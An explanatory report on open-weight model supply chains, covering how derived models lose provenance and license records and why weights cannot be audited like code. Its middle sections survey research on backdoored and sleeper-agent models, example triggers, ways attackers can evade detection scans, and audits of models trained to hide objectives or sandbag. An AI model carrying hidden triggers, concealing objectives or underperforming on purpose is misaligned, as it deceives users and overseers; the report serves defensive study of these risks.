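# Opaque Model Weights and the Missing Record of Where Open-Weight Models Come From

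## Weights, derived models and the chain of copies

An open-weight model is an AI model whose weights anyone can download. Weights are the learned numbers that, together with the model's architecture, determine how it behaves. Well-known examples include Meta's Llama, Alibaba's Qwen and Google's Gemma families. Some developers also publish their training data and code, but many do not. Most open-weight models are on a hub, a site that hosts models for download. The main hub is Hugging Face, whose *Models* page showed a count of 3,192,960 in late October 2026.

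People who download a model can usually change it and publish the result, which others can change in turn. A model inside a hospital's software may be several such changes removed from the one its original developer trained, and the people who made those changes may never have been in contact. If the original turns out to have a flaw, its developer can correct it, but the copies keep any flaw they inherited until somebody downstream finds out and acts. Whether anyone does depends partly on what they can learn from the model file and what record of the model's origins has survived.

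### What a download contains

A language model converts text into numbers, passes them through a stack of layers that multiply and add them, and converts the result back into text. The weights are the multipliers. The architecture specifies the number of layers, the width of each one, and the order of the operations. Training starts from random weights. The training software runs a batch of text through the model, measures how badly it predicted the next word, and adjusts every weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error. After many repetitions, the weights encode a great deal about language and the world, although no person chose any of their values.

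A typical download has one or more large files of weights, a short configuration file that describes the architecture, and the files used to split text into the pieces the model works on. The weight file is essentially a table of named arrays. Seven billion weights at 16 bits each take up about 14 gigabytes. The download includes neither the training data nor a log of the training. On the hub, it comes with a model card, a page that describes the model. The card has optional machine-readable fields, including one for the base model, from which this model was made. The publisher fills in the card by hand or with a script, and the weights work just as well if the base model field is empty.

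### Making one model from another

Suppose developer A trains and publishes a general language model, also called A. Developer B wants a model that handles medical text, so it fine-tunes A, which means training it further on new data, to produce model B. This training starts from A's weights instead of random ones, so each weight in B equals the matching weight in A plus a usually small change. The architecture stays the same, and the two files have the same size and array names.

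Developer B could also have trained an adapter, a small set of added weights, while leaving A's own weights fixed. In the most common method, low-rank adaptation (LoRA), the adapter for a weight matrix W consists of two thin matrices P and Q, and the model computes with W + PQ instead of W. A 4,096 by 4,096 matrix has about 16.8 million weights, while its adapter at rank 16 (the narrow dimension of P and Q) has 131,072, less than one percent as many. An adapter does nothing without its base model, so anyone who runs it has to know what that base is. But if someone computes W + PQ and saves the sum, the result looks like any other fine-tune, and people can run it without knowing the base.

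Developer C merges B with an unrelated storytelling model that has the same architecture but a different author. Merging combines the weights of two or more models into one model. The simplest method, a weighted average, multiplies each weight in B by a fraction λ and the matching weight in the other model by 1 − λ, then adds the results. This requires no training, and an ordinary computer can often do it in minutes. Averaging tends to work best when the models share a base, since weights in the same position then play similar roles. Other methods stack layers from different models or average only some of the changes from the base model.

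Developer D wants to run C on a phone and quantizes it, storing the weights at lower precision. At four bits, a weight can take only sixteen values, which are multiplied by a scale factor shared by a small block of weights to cover the right range. If the scale is 0.02, weights of 0.0731 and 0.0788 both become 4 × 0.02 = 0.08, and the difference between them cannot be recovered from the quantized model. The model shrinks to a little over a quarter of its 16-bit size, and Developer D ships it inside an app.

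Unlike all of these, distillation transfers behavior without copying weights. A developer trains one model on the outputs of another, and the two can differ in size and architecture. A model distilled from D would still get some of its behavior from A, but comparing its weights with A's might not reveal the link.

### The chain as a graph

*AI Supply Chains* (Hopkins, Cen and colleagues, 2025) describes such arrangements as a directed graph, G = (V, E). Each node in V is a model or a dataset. Each edge in E runs from a component to something made from it and represents the operation used to make it. A node is a parent of any node its edges lead to, and an ancestor of any node that can be reached from it by following one or more edges. In the example, B has two parents, A and the set of medical texts. C also has two, B and the storytelling model. D has one parent, C, but its ancestors also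 include A, B, the medical texts and the storytelling model. D is three hops from A, where a hop is one step from parent to child.

The datasets matter here because they often come from other organizations. Hopkins and colleagues give the example of an app that transcribes and summarizes doctors' visits. One organization supplies the language model, the app's developer fine-tunes it, and two unrelated hospitals supply the data, so the app has four contributors.

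Drawing the graph is easy for someone who knows all the steps, but working backwards from the finished model is much harder. Hopkins and colleagues contrast Lego bricks, which keep their shape and color when connected, with a blended soup. Different sets of upstream operations can yield a final model with the same behavior, so the behavior alone does not determine which set produced it. The averaging in C is an example, because infinitely many pairs of numbers have the same average.

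Developers also tend to see only a short way back through the graph. Hopkins and colleagues model this as knowledge of ancestors up to *m* hops away, and call anything that happens among more distant ancestors a hidden interaction. If developer D knows only about C, then *m* is 1. The example calls the storytelling model and A "unrelated", but this means only that developer C knew of no relation. If the two had learned from some of the same text, C might be overconfident about that material, and developer D would have no reason to check for it.

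### How large the chain is

*A First Look at Model Supply Chain* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) provides the most detailed measurements. The researchers collected the model-card data of all 1,817,398 public models on Hugging Face on 25 June 2025 and extracted the parent models that publishers had declared. Hugging Face classifies these relations as fine-tune, adapter, merge or quantization, but the researchers counted adapters as fine-tunes. They also tracked the hub through 17 weekly snapshots, checked the cards of 378 popular text-generation models by hand, and ran risk benchmarks across 105 parent–child relations.

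The paper reports 540,838 declared relations and the same number of derived models, meaning models made from one or more others. Both counts cannot be exactly right, since a merged model has at least two parents. The breakdown by type adds up to a count of models, so the number of declared relations is probably somewhat higher. A larger problem is that publishers leave many parents undeclared.

Only 31% of the models have a declared parent or child, but they account for 88% of downloads. These downloads are concentrated near the start of each chain. Chen and colleagues divided each chain into thirds and found that models in the upstream third averaged 469,382 downloads, compared with 1,029 in the downstream third.

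For some models, though, people download a copy like D more often than the original. On the hub's list of trending models in October 2026, a language model called flint had about 14,000 downloads, while another publisher's copy in GGUF, a file format used mostly for quantized models, had 178,000. Spark-X2.6-4B had about 8,000 downloads, and its GGUF version had 147,000. A trending list is not a representative sample.

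Fine-tuning accounts for 79.0% of the derived models in the Fudan data, quantization for 18.6% and merging for 2.4%. These shares are less certain than the decimals suggest. In *HuggingGraph*, Rahman, Gao and Ji (2025) built a second graph of the same hub five days later, which included datasets as well as models. The two counts compare as follows.

| Type of derived model | Chen and colleagues | Rahman and colleagues |
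|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned, including adapters | 427,475 | 194,465 |
| Quantized | 100,564 | 98,143 |
| Merged | 12,799 | 13,028 |
| All | 540,838 | 305,636 |

The counts of quantized and merged models are nearly the same. Almost all of the difference is in the fine-tunes, which make up only 64% of derived models in the second graph. Rahman and colleagues also list 79,254 adapters separately, about a quarter of their derived models. Fine-tuning is the most common type in both counts, but its exact share depends on how a team collects the data.

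Chen and colleagues count a chain as a path that runs from parent to child until no further descendants remain. They find about a million chains, averaging six hops. Some 60% have five hops or fewer, and 5.9% have more than 15. Because this average is taken over paths, it almost certainly doesn't show how far the typical derived model is from its origin. A merged model lies on every path that runs through any of its parents, and one model in the data has 65 parents, so a few heavily merged families generate an enormous number of paths. Merging is the most frequent operation in 48.5% of chains, although it produces only 2.4% of derived models.

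Of the 25,184 families that descend from a single root, 80% have five models or fewer. The largest has 32,554 members, 32,497 of them direct children of its root, Qwen1.5-0.5B, a small Alibaba model. So most derived models are probably one or two hops from a root, with a minority much deeper. The longest chain runs 40 hops, from Cohere's Command R to a model named command-r-1-layer. The name suggests that somebody was removing layers one at a time, so all 40 hops may be one person's project. The invented example, at three hops, is deeper than the usual fine-tune, but 54% of paths involve more than one type of operation, as it does.

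The hub has grown by about three quarters since the Fudan team's crawl. Hugging Face had 2.43 million public model repositories at the start of 2026 and 2.96 million seven months later, according to its summer report, as covered in *过去7个月，美国开源模型向中国“抄作业”* on the Chinese financial news site 华尔街见闻. In September 2026, programs that identified themselves as AI agents created about one in seven new repositories of all kinds, as the news site 凤凰网 reported in *Hugging Face最新报告* (2026). Among models, 85.6% have fewer than 200 lifetime downloads, and 1.5% of the repositories account for 99.2% of all downloads. Anyone trying to repair the record could therefore cover nearly everything that people download directly by documenting roughly 44,000 repositories well, though this would not cover copies passed on inside apps.

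The number of models that descend from a given family is harder to determine. In March 2026 Hugging Face (2026) counted more than 113,000 derivatives of Qwen, or over 200,000 if every model with a Qwen tag is included. Its summer report, which Constellation Research quotes, gave 151,448. In the same month Alibaba, Qwen's developer, told Fortune (2026) that the figure was above 300,000, about twice the summer report's count. Different rules about what counts as a derivative may account for much of the variation. The summer report also ranks Unsloth, a community account that publishes quantized and ready-to-fine-tune builds, as the third-largest source of derivatives. Many developers therefore build on an intermediary's copy rather than the original.

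### When A releases version 2

Suppose developer A discovers that prompts in a certain odd format make the model ignore its safety training, so it trains the flaw away and publishes version 2. The fix does not reach B, C or D. In ordinary software, an app usually refers to a library by name and version, and a developer can often swap in the patched release. But a derived model's weights already incorporate its parent's, so there is no separate part to swap.

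The app's developer now needs to know whether D has the flaw. It may be intact, or the medical fine-tuning or the averaging in C may have weakened it. D's weights determine the answer, but they are billions of numbers, and nobody can tell from them how the model will respond to every prompt. This difficulty in predicting behavior would exist even if D had come directly from developer A with complete documentation.

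The developer may also not know that A's announcement concerns the app. D's file works without any mention of C or A, and if the model cards along the way are incomplete, nothing connects the warning to the app. A perfect record of D's history would solve this second problem. The developer would learn that D descends from A and that a version 2 exists, but not whether the flaw survived the three steps from A to D. A perfect test of D's behavior would expose the flaw, but not show that it came from A or that A's developer had already fixed it.

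## Why reading the weights does not show what a model will do

The developer who ships model D has a complete copy of it and wants to know whether one odd prompt format makes it ignore its safety training. A developer could often answer a similar question about an ordinary program by reading its source code. Reading the weights does not answer it, so the developer has to rely on indirect checks, each of which can miss the flaw.

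### Tracing code and tracing weights

Suppose a programmer hides a line in a login system that lets in anyone who types a certain password. A reviewer can search the code for every place where the program grants access, find the line, and see what it does. If the vendor supplies only the compiled program, the work takes longer, but reverse-engineering tools can turn the file back into readable instructions, and the password check is still at a definite place among them. *You Can't Reverse Engineer Your Way Out of the AI Supply Chain Problem* (2026), an essay from the software security company Semgrep, rests on the contrast between programs, which a distrustful buyer can take apart, and models, for which the buyer has no equivalent method. The essay goes too far in claiming that these tools can give a total description of what a program does, since no method can do that for every program,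 but they do let a reviewer connect a particular instruction to a particular effect.

A single weight may help to process a recipe, a poem and a question about drug doses, and its effect depends on many other weights. In *ToxScreen*, Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026) deleted parts of models to look for the location of backdoors, which are hidden behaviors planted in a model that appear only when a particular trigger is present. Some of their backdoors switched off refusals, and others made answers negative in tone. Removing half of certain components cut the success of both kinds by roughly half or more, but also lowered the models' scores on a general-knowledge test by about a quarter. When the researchers removed 90%, the knowledge score fell to the level of guessing, yet the negative-tone backdoor worked more often than before.

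A model's closest equivalent to source code is its training data and training program, but training data that passes a safety screen can still produce a misaligned model.

### Two files with the same behavior

A very small network shows why the position of a number in a weight file means so little. It takes one number x and has two hidden units, each of which multiplies x by a weight and outputs the result, or zero if the result is negative. The network then multiplies each unit's output by another weight and adds the two:

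y = 3 × max(0, 2x) + 5 × max(0, −x)

The file stores the weights as 2, −1, 3, 5. For x = 1 the output is 6, and for x = −1 it is 5. Swapping the two hidden units changes the file to −1, 2, 5, 3. Every position now holds a different number, but the output is the same for every x because the order of addition does not matter. Ten hidden units in a layer can be arranged in 3,628,800 ways without changing the output, and layers in language models have thousands of units. Two files can therefore differ at almost every position and still produce the same outputs, which is one thing that complicates testing whether one model was derived from another.

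Conversely, changing a single number in the file can change what the network does. Changing only the 5 in the original file to −5 leaves the output the same for every positive x, because the second unit outputs zero for those inputs, but for x = −1 the output becomes −5 instead of 5. Someone who tested the network only on positive numbers would conclude that the two versions were the same.

### How far testing with prompts can go

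The most direct way to check a language model is to send it prompts and examine the answers. An auditor can do this without the weights, but the number of prompts limits what the result can show. If a model fails on a fraction p of prompts, the probability that it passes all of n randomly chosen prompts is (1 − p)ⁿ. If it does pass them all, the auditor can rule out, with 95% confidence, any p that would make this probability less than 0.05, which is any p above 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or approximately 3/n. So 10,000 random prompts without a failure bound the failure rate at about 0.03%.

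That bound is useful for faults that turn up in ordinary use, although a service with a million prompts a day could still have 300 failures a day within it. The bound holds only if the prompts in use resemble the prompts in the test. They may not if the model has a backdoor, because anyone who knows the trigger can choose to use it.

*A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026) describes a model that answers questions about capital cities correctly unless the prompt begins with "Quartz ledger:", in which case it agrees with whatever wrong answer the user suggests. The trigger is four tokens long (tokens are the pieces into which a model splits text), and the model has a vocabulary of 49,152 tokens. There are about 5.8 × 10¹⁸ possible four-token sequences, and trying them all at a million per second would take around 185,000 years. A model could therefore pass a test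 of 10,000 random prompts and still have a backdoor that works every time its trigger appears.

In practice, triggers are often less exact than this. In *The Trigger in the Haystack*, Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026) tried random subsets of a five-token trigger on models they had backdoored. In the smallest model, with 270 million weights, one token was enough to activate the backdoor about half the time. An 8-billion-weight Llama model often responded to three or more tokens. Hughes and colleagues planted a trigger made of phrases referring to Joe Biden and found that the names of Donald Trump and Barack Obama also worked, in up to 97% of attempts. An auditor may therefore need to find only part of the trigger, or something close to it. Bullwinkel and colleagues caution that an attacker could train a model not to respond to these near misses.

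Testing is much easier once developer A announces which prompt format causes the flaw. The app's developer can then run a few hundred prompts in that format to see how often D misbehaves, instead of searching for a format that nobody has described.

### Measuring activity inside the model

An auditor with the weights can also record a model's activations, the intermediate numbers it computes while processing a prompt. A common tool, the linear probe, uses a weighted sum of the activations to sort prompts into two classes. Anthropic researchers built probes for "sleeper agents", test models that behave well until a trigger appears. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), these probes reached an AUROC above 99%. Given a random prompt that sets off the bad behavior and a random one that does not, such a probe scores the first higher more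 than 99% of the time. The probes worked even when they were built from examples that contained no hint of the trigger.

This is a strong result for monitoring a model in use, but it helps less in an audit before release. The probe detects activity that occurs when the trigger is in the prompt, so it will find nothing if none of the auditor's prompts contains the trigger.

Working backwards from a known bad behavior to its trigger is harder. Qin, Hua and colleagues tried this for triggers with a meaning, such as a statement that the year is 2028, but not for arbitrary strings. Their tools recovered the triggers of toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings.

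Even a correct detection may not explain the behavior. *LLM Forensics* (2026), by researchers at Inria Paris, studied models with 1 billion and 8 billion weights that switched from English to French or German after a trigger. The researchers broke the models' activations into separate features, some of which identified triggered prompts almost perfectly. But those features did not necessarily control the switch, and removing certain other features suppressed it.

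### Comparing a model with its relatives

An auditor who knows the base model can ask what the fine-tuning changed, which is a narrower question than what all the weights do. Khilar's method addresses this question without running the suspect model.

The method starts by subtracting the weights of a trusted model from those of a suspect model made from the same base, which gives the change ΔW = W(suspect) − W(trusted). For each token in the vocabulary, the base model supplies a vector x that represents the token at the input to a given layer. The length of ΔW·x indicates how strongly the change acts on that token. If fine-tuning trained the model to detect a particular word, this length should be unusually large for that word.

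These raw values are almost useless on their own, because fine-tunes of the same base model tend to amplify the same directions. Values from two unrelated harmless fine-tunes correlated at 0.78. Khilar therefore measures the same quantity in a handful of clean fine-tunes and calculates how many standard deviations the suspect model's value is above their average. The method picks the token with the highest score, which was "ledger" for "Quartz ledger:".

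Khilar fixed the procedure in advance and applied it to 14 models with ordinary backdoors, built on SmolLM2-360M and GPT-2-medium. The test identified a token from the trigger in all 14. At first, it also flagged two of six clean models, and Khilar traced these false positives to differences in training recipes. After Khilar rescaled the changes to a common size, the test flagged none of the six and still detected every backdoor.

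Both of these models are tiny by current standards, and Khilar makes no claim for models much above a billion weights. The method also ignores tokens that are not alphabetic or have fewer than three letters, so it would miss a trigger made of digits. An attacker who knows the test can defeat it. When Khilar reset every weight the test examines to its base value, the backdoor still worked 97% of the time, so the test finds a trace of the trigger, not the part of the model that carries out the behavior.

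*Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (Haselhorst, Flek and Mai, 2026) describes a method that does not require the suspect model's exact base. The auditor takes a public model assumed to be clean, possibly from another family, and trains it to reproduce the suspect's activations on roughly 10,000 harmless prompts. This copy learns the suspect's ordinary behavior but gets no examples of the hidden one. The auditor then runs both models on a larger set of prompts and looks for the prompts where their activations differ most.

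In one test, the suspect model produced a quotation from Voldemort whenever a user wrote obsessively about Harry Potter. The researchers ranked 518 groups of prompts by the difference between the two models, then scored each ranking from 0 to 1 by how near the top it placed the relevant groups. The ranking for the Harry Potter model scored 0.78, compared with 0.18 for a random order. For a sleeper agent triggered by an arbitrary string, the ranking scored 0.40, compared with 0.17 for a random order. The method requires some prompts close to the trigger. The researchers added a few groups of such prompts by hand, reasoning that any large collection would contain some, but this is more plausible for Harry Potter than for an arbitrary string.

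### Scanning for backdoors

Microsoft's scanner, which Bullwinkel and colleagues describe, works without a base model or a guess at the trigger. It relies on models tending to memorize the examples that planted the backdoor. The scanner gives the model only the formatting that normally comes just before a user's message and has it continue from there under 510 sampling settings. It then collects strings that recur in the output and tests them as triggers. A real trigger tends to leave three signs: the model gives it little attention while processing the rest of the prompt, the output becomes less varied, and the answer departs from the usual one. The scanner ranks the candidates by these signs and checks whether any of the top ten substantially changes the model's behavior.

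The scanner described in Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) detected 36 of 41 models with a backdoor that produced a fixed sentence and five of six that wrote insecure code when triggered. It raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. The models had between 270 million and 14 billion weights. For the insecure-code models, the final check counted security flaws in the output, so the researchers had already chosen what kind of harm to look for. An auditor worried about biased medical advice would need a different measure. Microsoft also warns that the scanner works best when the trigger leads to one fixed response, and recommends it as one defense among several.

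Raising no false alarms on 13 clean models is weak evidence that the false-alarm rate is low. By the same calculation as before, the result is compatible with a rate of up to about 21%. Even a 1% rate would flag some 32,000 harmless models on a hub with 3.2 million.

Hughes and colleagues tested a harder situation, in which the defender knows what bad behavior to look for but has no trusted model for comparison. They built about 800 backdoored models, from 1 billion to 70 billion weights. In the main test, they added the real trigger to a list of about 24,000 random tokens and measured how often each entry produced the bad behavior. The real trigger ranked first in 14 of 28 cases and in the top three in 17. These figures overstate a real defender's chances, since a real defender could not put the trigger on the list. Three methods that searched without such a list never found the trigger,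 but they did find strings that broke the model's safety training in other ways.

False hits were common in some models. In one safety classifier, 97% of the random tokens made the model label a harmful prompt as safe, so the trigger's first-place ranking was uninformative. In another model, the trigger ranked 345th. Hughes and colleagues could remove most of the false hits by also measuring how each token affected the model's internal refusal mechanism, but concluded that no method reliably finds every backdoor.

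A positive scan also does not show whether anybody planted the behavior. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), the final report of a US intelligence research program that began in 2020, describes "natural" trojans. A model picks up these weaknesses from ordinary data, for example by learning to associate cows with grass, and an attacker can exploit them as if they were planted. In the program's competitions, searching for triggers was arguably the most successful approach, while statistical analysis of the weights alone was fast but performed worse on large models. Reese and colleagues regard language models as an unsolved problem because they accept so many possible inputs. They also found no way to be certain that a repair had removed a trojan completely.

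### How much access helps an auditor

Blind audits measure more directly how much each kind of access helps auditors. In these experiments, one group gives models hidden behaviors and another tries to find them without knowing what they are. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks and colleagues trained a model to exploit flaws in how its answers were scored and to conceal that it was doing so. Three of four human teams found the hidden objective, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026). Human teams cannot repeat an audit once they know the answer, so Sheshadri and colleagues used an AI investigator instead.

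The researchers trained 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviors, such as flattering users or quietly favoring Russia's geopolitical interests. Half learned the behavior from example conversations and half from invented documents that described it. The researchers then trained all of them not to confess, using two methods, one more effective than the other. The investigator, Claude Haiku 4.5, could always chat with the model and in most runs had one other tool. It ended each run with ten guesses about the hidden behavior, and the run counted as a success if any of them was right. The researchers tested each combination of model and tool 16 times.

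| What the investigator could use | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Chat only | 35.5% |
| Chat, plus many passages for the model to continue without chat formatting | 58.0% |
| Chat, plus many user messages written by the model itself | 53.2% |
| Chat, plus many answers whose opening words the tool had chosen | 51.6% |
| Chat, plus a change to the activations meant to make the model more honest | 22.3% |

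The three best tools only put text into the model and read what came out. Tools that worked with the activations helped somewhat on the easier models, raising the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% for those trained on documents and given the weaker training against confession. On models with the stronger training, the investigator did slightly worse with these tools. The change intended to increase honesty led models to admit to faults they did not have, which the investigator then pursued.

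Results for individual behaviors varied widely around these averages. One model was skeptical of AI regulation, but only when discussing specific laws. The investigator identified this in one run of 16 with chat alone, in 14 with a tool that described the activations in plain language, and in 15 with the chosen opening words. For models that gave only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers, none of the activation tools helped, but the investigator identified the behavior in 14 or 15 runs of 16 by having the model write user messages.

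Access to the weights still matters for auditing, because the best tools need control over the exact text that reaches the model, including the formatting around it. Anyone who runs the weights has that control, but many hosted services do not offer it. The hidden behaviors also came from narrow fine-tuning, which may make them easier to find than behaviors that arise more diffusely in training.

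A harder audit gave worse results. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) studied models that deliberately underperform on tests of their abilities. A red team at the UK AI Security Institute and its partners prepared five models, two of which underperformed, and gave the other three distracting habits. The blue team first had 160 person-hours to study the models' answers, try different prompts and probe the activations. It correctly identified one underperforming model, missed the other and wrongly accused all three harmless models. A probe pointed to the model the team caught, but probes also produced false alarms.

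In a second phase of 80 person-hours, the blue team could also train the models, which normally requires the weights. It then classified two of five correctly, still fewer than expected from coin tosses. Training on a single correct example of the test task restored full performance in both underperforming models, but it sometimes improved the harmless models too, so it was more useful as a remedy than as a test. With so few models and one blue team, the experiment cannot provide a general detection rate, but it shows that access to the weights did not guarantee a correct classification.

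### What the proofs cover

In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, some backdoored models cannot be told apart from honestly trained ones by any efficient algorithm, even with full access to the weights. Their full-access proofs cover two simple kinds of model, one based on random Fourier features and the other a random network with a single hidden layer.

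In *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026) extended the result to deep networks and to auditors with unlimited computing power, who could do only slightly better than guessing. Their proof applies to feedforward networks whose first layer is fixed, random and compresses its input, whose later layers neither magnify nor shrink differences too much, and whose inputs are whole numbers within a limited range. They also describe an earlier proof that covers some language models, but it requires even models without backdoors to contain deliberately scrambled circuits and is far from practical.

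None of this shows that an ordinary fine-tune of Llama or Qwen can contain an undetectable backdoor. Khilar points out that the proofs apply to attackers who construct the weights themselves, while many real attackers would have to plant the behavior by training on poisoned data. Such training may leave traces, as it did in Khilar's small models, but there is no proof that it always does, so a clean scan does not guarantee that a model has no backdoor.

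### The dispute over open weights

Semgrep concludes that companies that deploy open-weight models accept a serious black-box risk. Nobody can reliably tell from the weights whether someone has tampered with a model, and a compromised model may never fail obviously. It might just write less secure code or give slightly biased recommendations. Semgrep acknowledges there is no public evidence of deliberate poisoning in widely used open models. It calls for independent auditors and better records of where models come from.

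flyingpenguin's *Why Semgrep Is Wrong About Open Weights*, a reply on a security blog, agrees about the records but rejects the emphasis on open weights. Comparing weights, reconstructing triggers and probing activations all require access to the model, so having the weights is what makes an independent audit possible. The provider of a closed model can also replace it without telling anyone, whereas a downloaded file stays the same and an audit of it remains valid.

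flyingpenguin is right that publishing the weights does not make a model harder to check. A closed model is just as opaque to outsiders, and they have fewer ways to test it. They can still prompt it, and prompting alone did better than the activation tools in AuditBench, but the best techniques there needed more control than many hosted services allow. Semgrep is also right that these checks fall well short of what a reviewer can do with a program. The 99% figure that flyingpenguin cites for Anthropic's probes comes from test models that Anthropic built itself, and Taylor and colleagues' auditors misjudged most of the models even though they had the weights.

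flyingpenguin also argues that a malicious fine-tune is a new file, so it cannot harm people who stick to the original release. That is true, but many developers choose a derived model because they want what somebody else changed. For them, the most informative check is often a comparison with the base, and the app's developer can make that comparison only after finding out that D came from C, C from B, and B from A.

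## How the record of a model's parents and license terms is lost

The app's developer wants to trace D back to A. The hub does not identify a model's parents from its files, so the developer depends mostly on what each publisher wrote on the model card.

On Hugging Face, the model card is a text file named README.md. It has a short header of machine-readable fields, followed by free text. The base model field holds the name of the parent's page, and the hub can label the link with one of four relation types. A datasets field can list the training data, and a license field holds a short tag such as "apache-2.0". Publishers can also explain any of this in the free text, which people can read but programs may misinterpret. Some upload the full license text as a separate file.

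The base model field gives a name but no version. If a developer uploaded version 2 of a base model to the same page under the same name, the cards of models built from the base model would not change, and readers could not tell which version each one came from. Chen and colleagues recommend that the hub also require a checksum of the base model, a hash that would identify the exact files.

### From A's card to D's

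Suppose A's license forbids surveillance uses and requires anyone who publishes a derived model to pass on the ban. B's developer fills in the base model field and copies A's license tag, but does not list the medical texts. C's developer merges B with the storytelling model, which has an Apache license and no such ban. The developer mentions both parents in the free text, but leaves the base model field empty and chooses the Apache tag. D's developer names C in the base model field and leaves the license field blank.

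| Step | What the new weight file keeps | What the publisher has to write down |
|---|---|---|
| A to B (fine-tuning) | A's architecture and slightly changed weights | A's name and version, the medical texts, A's license terms |
| B to C (merging) | A blend of two sets of weights | Both parents' names, the fraction λ, both sets of license terms |
| C to D (quantization) | Rounded weights | C's name and version, and the terms that apply to C |

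The app's developer can trace the model back to A by reading three cards, including the free text on C's card. But a program that reads only the fields stops at C. Even if no developer hides anything, someone who checks only D and its parent will see an Apache tag and won't learn of the ban.

The record can also be lost later, when somebody deletes a model's page. Chen and colleagues found that an average of 6,190 models disappeared from the hub each week over 17 weeks in 2025. Only 127 of these were base models, but their removal left 528 models further downstream untraceable. If C's page disappeared, D's base model field would point to nothing, and the sentence that named B would be gone.

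### How often publishers name the parents

For *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* (2026), Jewitt, Rajbahadur and colleagues collected the card fields of all 1,922,385 models on the hub on 8 August 2025. Publishers had named a base model for 29.6% of them and a training dataset for 7.1%.

A model trained from random weights has no parent, so its parent field should be empty, and the 70% figure is therefore not the share of models with a missing parent. Finding out how often the field is wrongly empty requires investigating individual models, which Chen and colleagues did for 378 of them. They drew the sample from the most-downloaded tenth of text-generation models and looked for each model's origins on developers' websites, in code repositories and in other official documentation.

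Of the 378 models, 177 had a declared parent, and 172 of those declarations (97%) were correct. The other 201 had none, but 79 of them did come from another model. The cards therefore named the correct parent for 172 of 251 derived models, or 69%. The researchers found no parent for the remaining 122 models, so about three in five blank fields were correct.

The true coverage may be lower than 69%, since the researchers could easily have missed a parent that nobody mentions in public. The sample is also weak evidence about obscure models or image generators. As a rough illustration, if each link independently had a 69% chance of being recorded, all three links from D to A would be recorded about a third of the time. In practice, omissions probably cluster, because some publishers are more careful than others.

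Some of the gaps are oversights. Google's card for gemma-2b-it, a version of Gemma fine-tuned to follow instructions, omitted the link to its base model. Other gaps arise because the hub has only a short list of labels for how a model relates to its base. The list has no entry for distillation, and it had none for format conversion when one publisher converted a small model to another file format and quantized it. Another publisher labeled a version of Qwen3-0.6B as a fine-tune, though it had only been converted to another format.

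Training data is harder to trace than parents. In the same sample, 285 of the 371 models that should have named a dataset did not. Even a named dataset may be untraceable. Jewitt and colleagues found 12,514 different dataset names on the cards they studied and could match only 10,193 to a dataset on the hub.

### Missing license texts

Permissive licenses such as MIT, Apache 2.0 and BSD allow almost any use, but they require people who redistribute the work to include the license text and keep the copyright notices. If the original publisher supplies only a license tag, people who redistribute the model have no notice to keep.

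Jewitt and colleagues checked for these texts in chains from a dataset to a model to an application on GitHub, a code-sharing site. They kept only chains in which all three carried a permissive label, which left 1,015 datasets, 4,077 models and 16,408 applications. The results therefore describe only a relatively well-documented part of the hub.

| What the repository contained | Datasets | Models | Applications |
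|---|---|---|---|
| Full license text | 3.5% | 4.2% | 91.9% |
| Copyright notice naming a holder | 3.0% | 4.8% | 76.4% |
| Both | 2.3% | 3.2% | 74.2% |

Large organizations did no better. Among 462 models and datasets from 15 prominent publishers, seven had both. One popular model for comparing sentences, all-MiniLM-L6-v2, had an Apache tag but no license text, and 907 applications in the data depended on it. The difference between the sites is probably due largely to their design. GitHub users expect a license file in a project's top-level folder, while Hugging Face treats the license mainly as a field on the model or dataset card.

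The researchers then checked whether the copyright notices from the few models and datasets that had both texts also appeared downstream. The notice appeared in 16 of 58 models trained on such a dataset. For links from such a model to an application, it appeared in the application in 121 of 2,104 cases. Their software required an exact match apart from punctuation and capitals, so it would have missed a reworded notice.

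The low figure for applications does not by itself show that developers broke licenses. The researchers identified applications by finding Python code that loads a model by its name on the hub. Such an application may download the weights when it runs and never redistribute them, so its developer may not have had to include the notice. For models and datasets, Jewitt and colleagues argue that a license tag without the license text leaves the permission ambiguous and exposes users to legal risk. They add that they are not lawyers and do not judge whether any particular license is binding.

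### How quickly use restrictions disappear

The example's ban on surveillance is an ethical-use restriction. Real licenses with such restrictions include Meta's Llama license and the OpenRAIL family. *A governance horizon for ethical-use constraints in open-weight AI models* (Xu, Ye and colleagues, 2026) measures how far these restrictions remain visible downstream, using an audit of 2,142,823 models on Hugging Face in October 2025.

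The researchers first built a graph linking parent models to their children. They used the card fields and searched the free text and model names for signs of a parent, which gave them 1,033,781 links. Chen and colleagues had found about 541,000 declared relations four months earlier. The hub's growth since then and merged models, which each add several links, may explain part of the gap, but it still suggests that many publishers name a parent only in prose or in the model's name.

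Some of the extra links are mistakes. The researchers compared their program's results with GPT-5's results for the same cards, and the two agreed well, with a combined accuracy score (F1) of 94%. But the program found a parent for about 31% of the models for which GPT-5 found none.

Next, they used a program to score license texts for prohibitions that mention harms such as surveillance, malware or hate speech. If a repository had only a recognized license tag, they used the standard text of that license. So a tag counted as evidence even without the license text that Jewitt and colleagues were looking for. They tested the program on 200 license texts labeled by a person and an AI model. Of the texts it flagged, 96% contained such restrictions, and it flagged 91% of all the texts that contained them.

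The audit then started from 1,916 models that had visible restrictions and no parents, and followed their descendants. The share of descendants with a visible restriction fell roughly exponentially. The fitted half-life is 1.31 hops, so the share after h hops is

r(h) = 2^(−h/1.31).

This gives 59% after one hop, 35% after two and 20% after three. D is three hops from A, so by this curve about one in five models at D's position would still show a restriction like A's. The curve summarizes very different families, and it counts source-descendant pairs, so models with several ancestors get extra weight.

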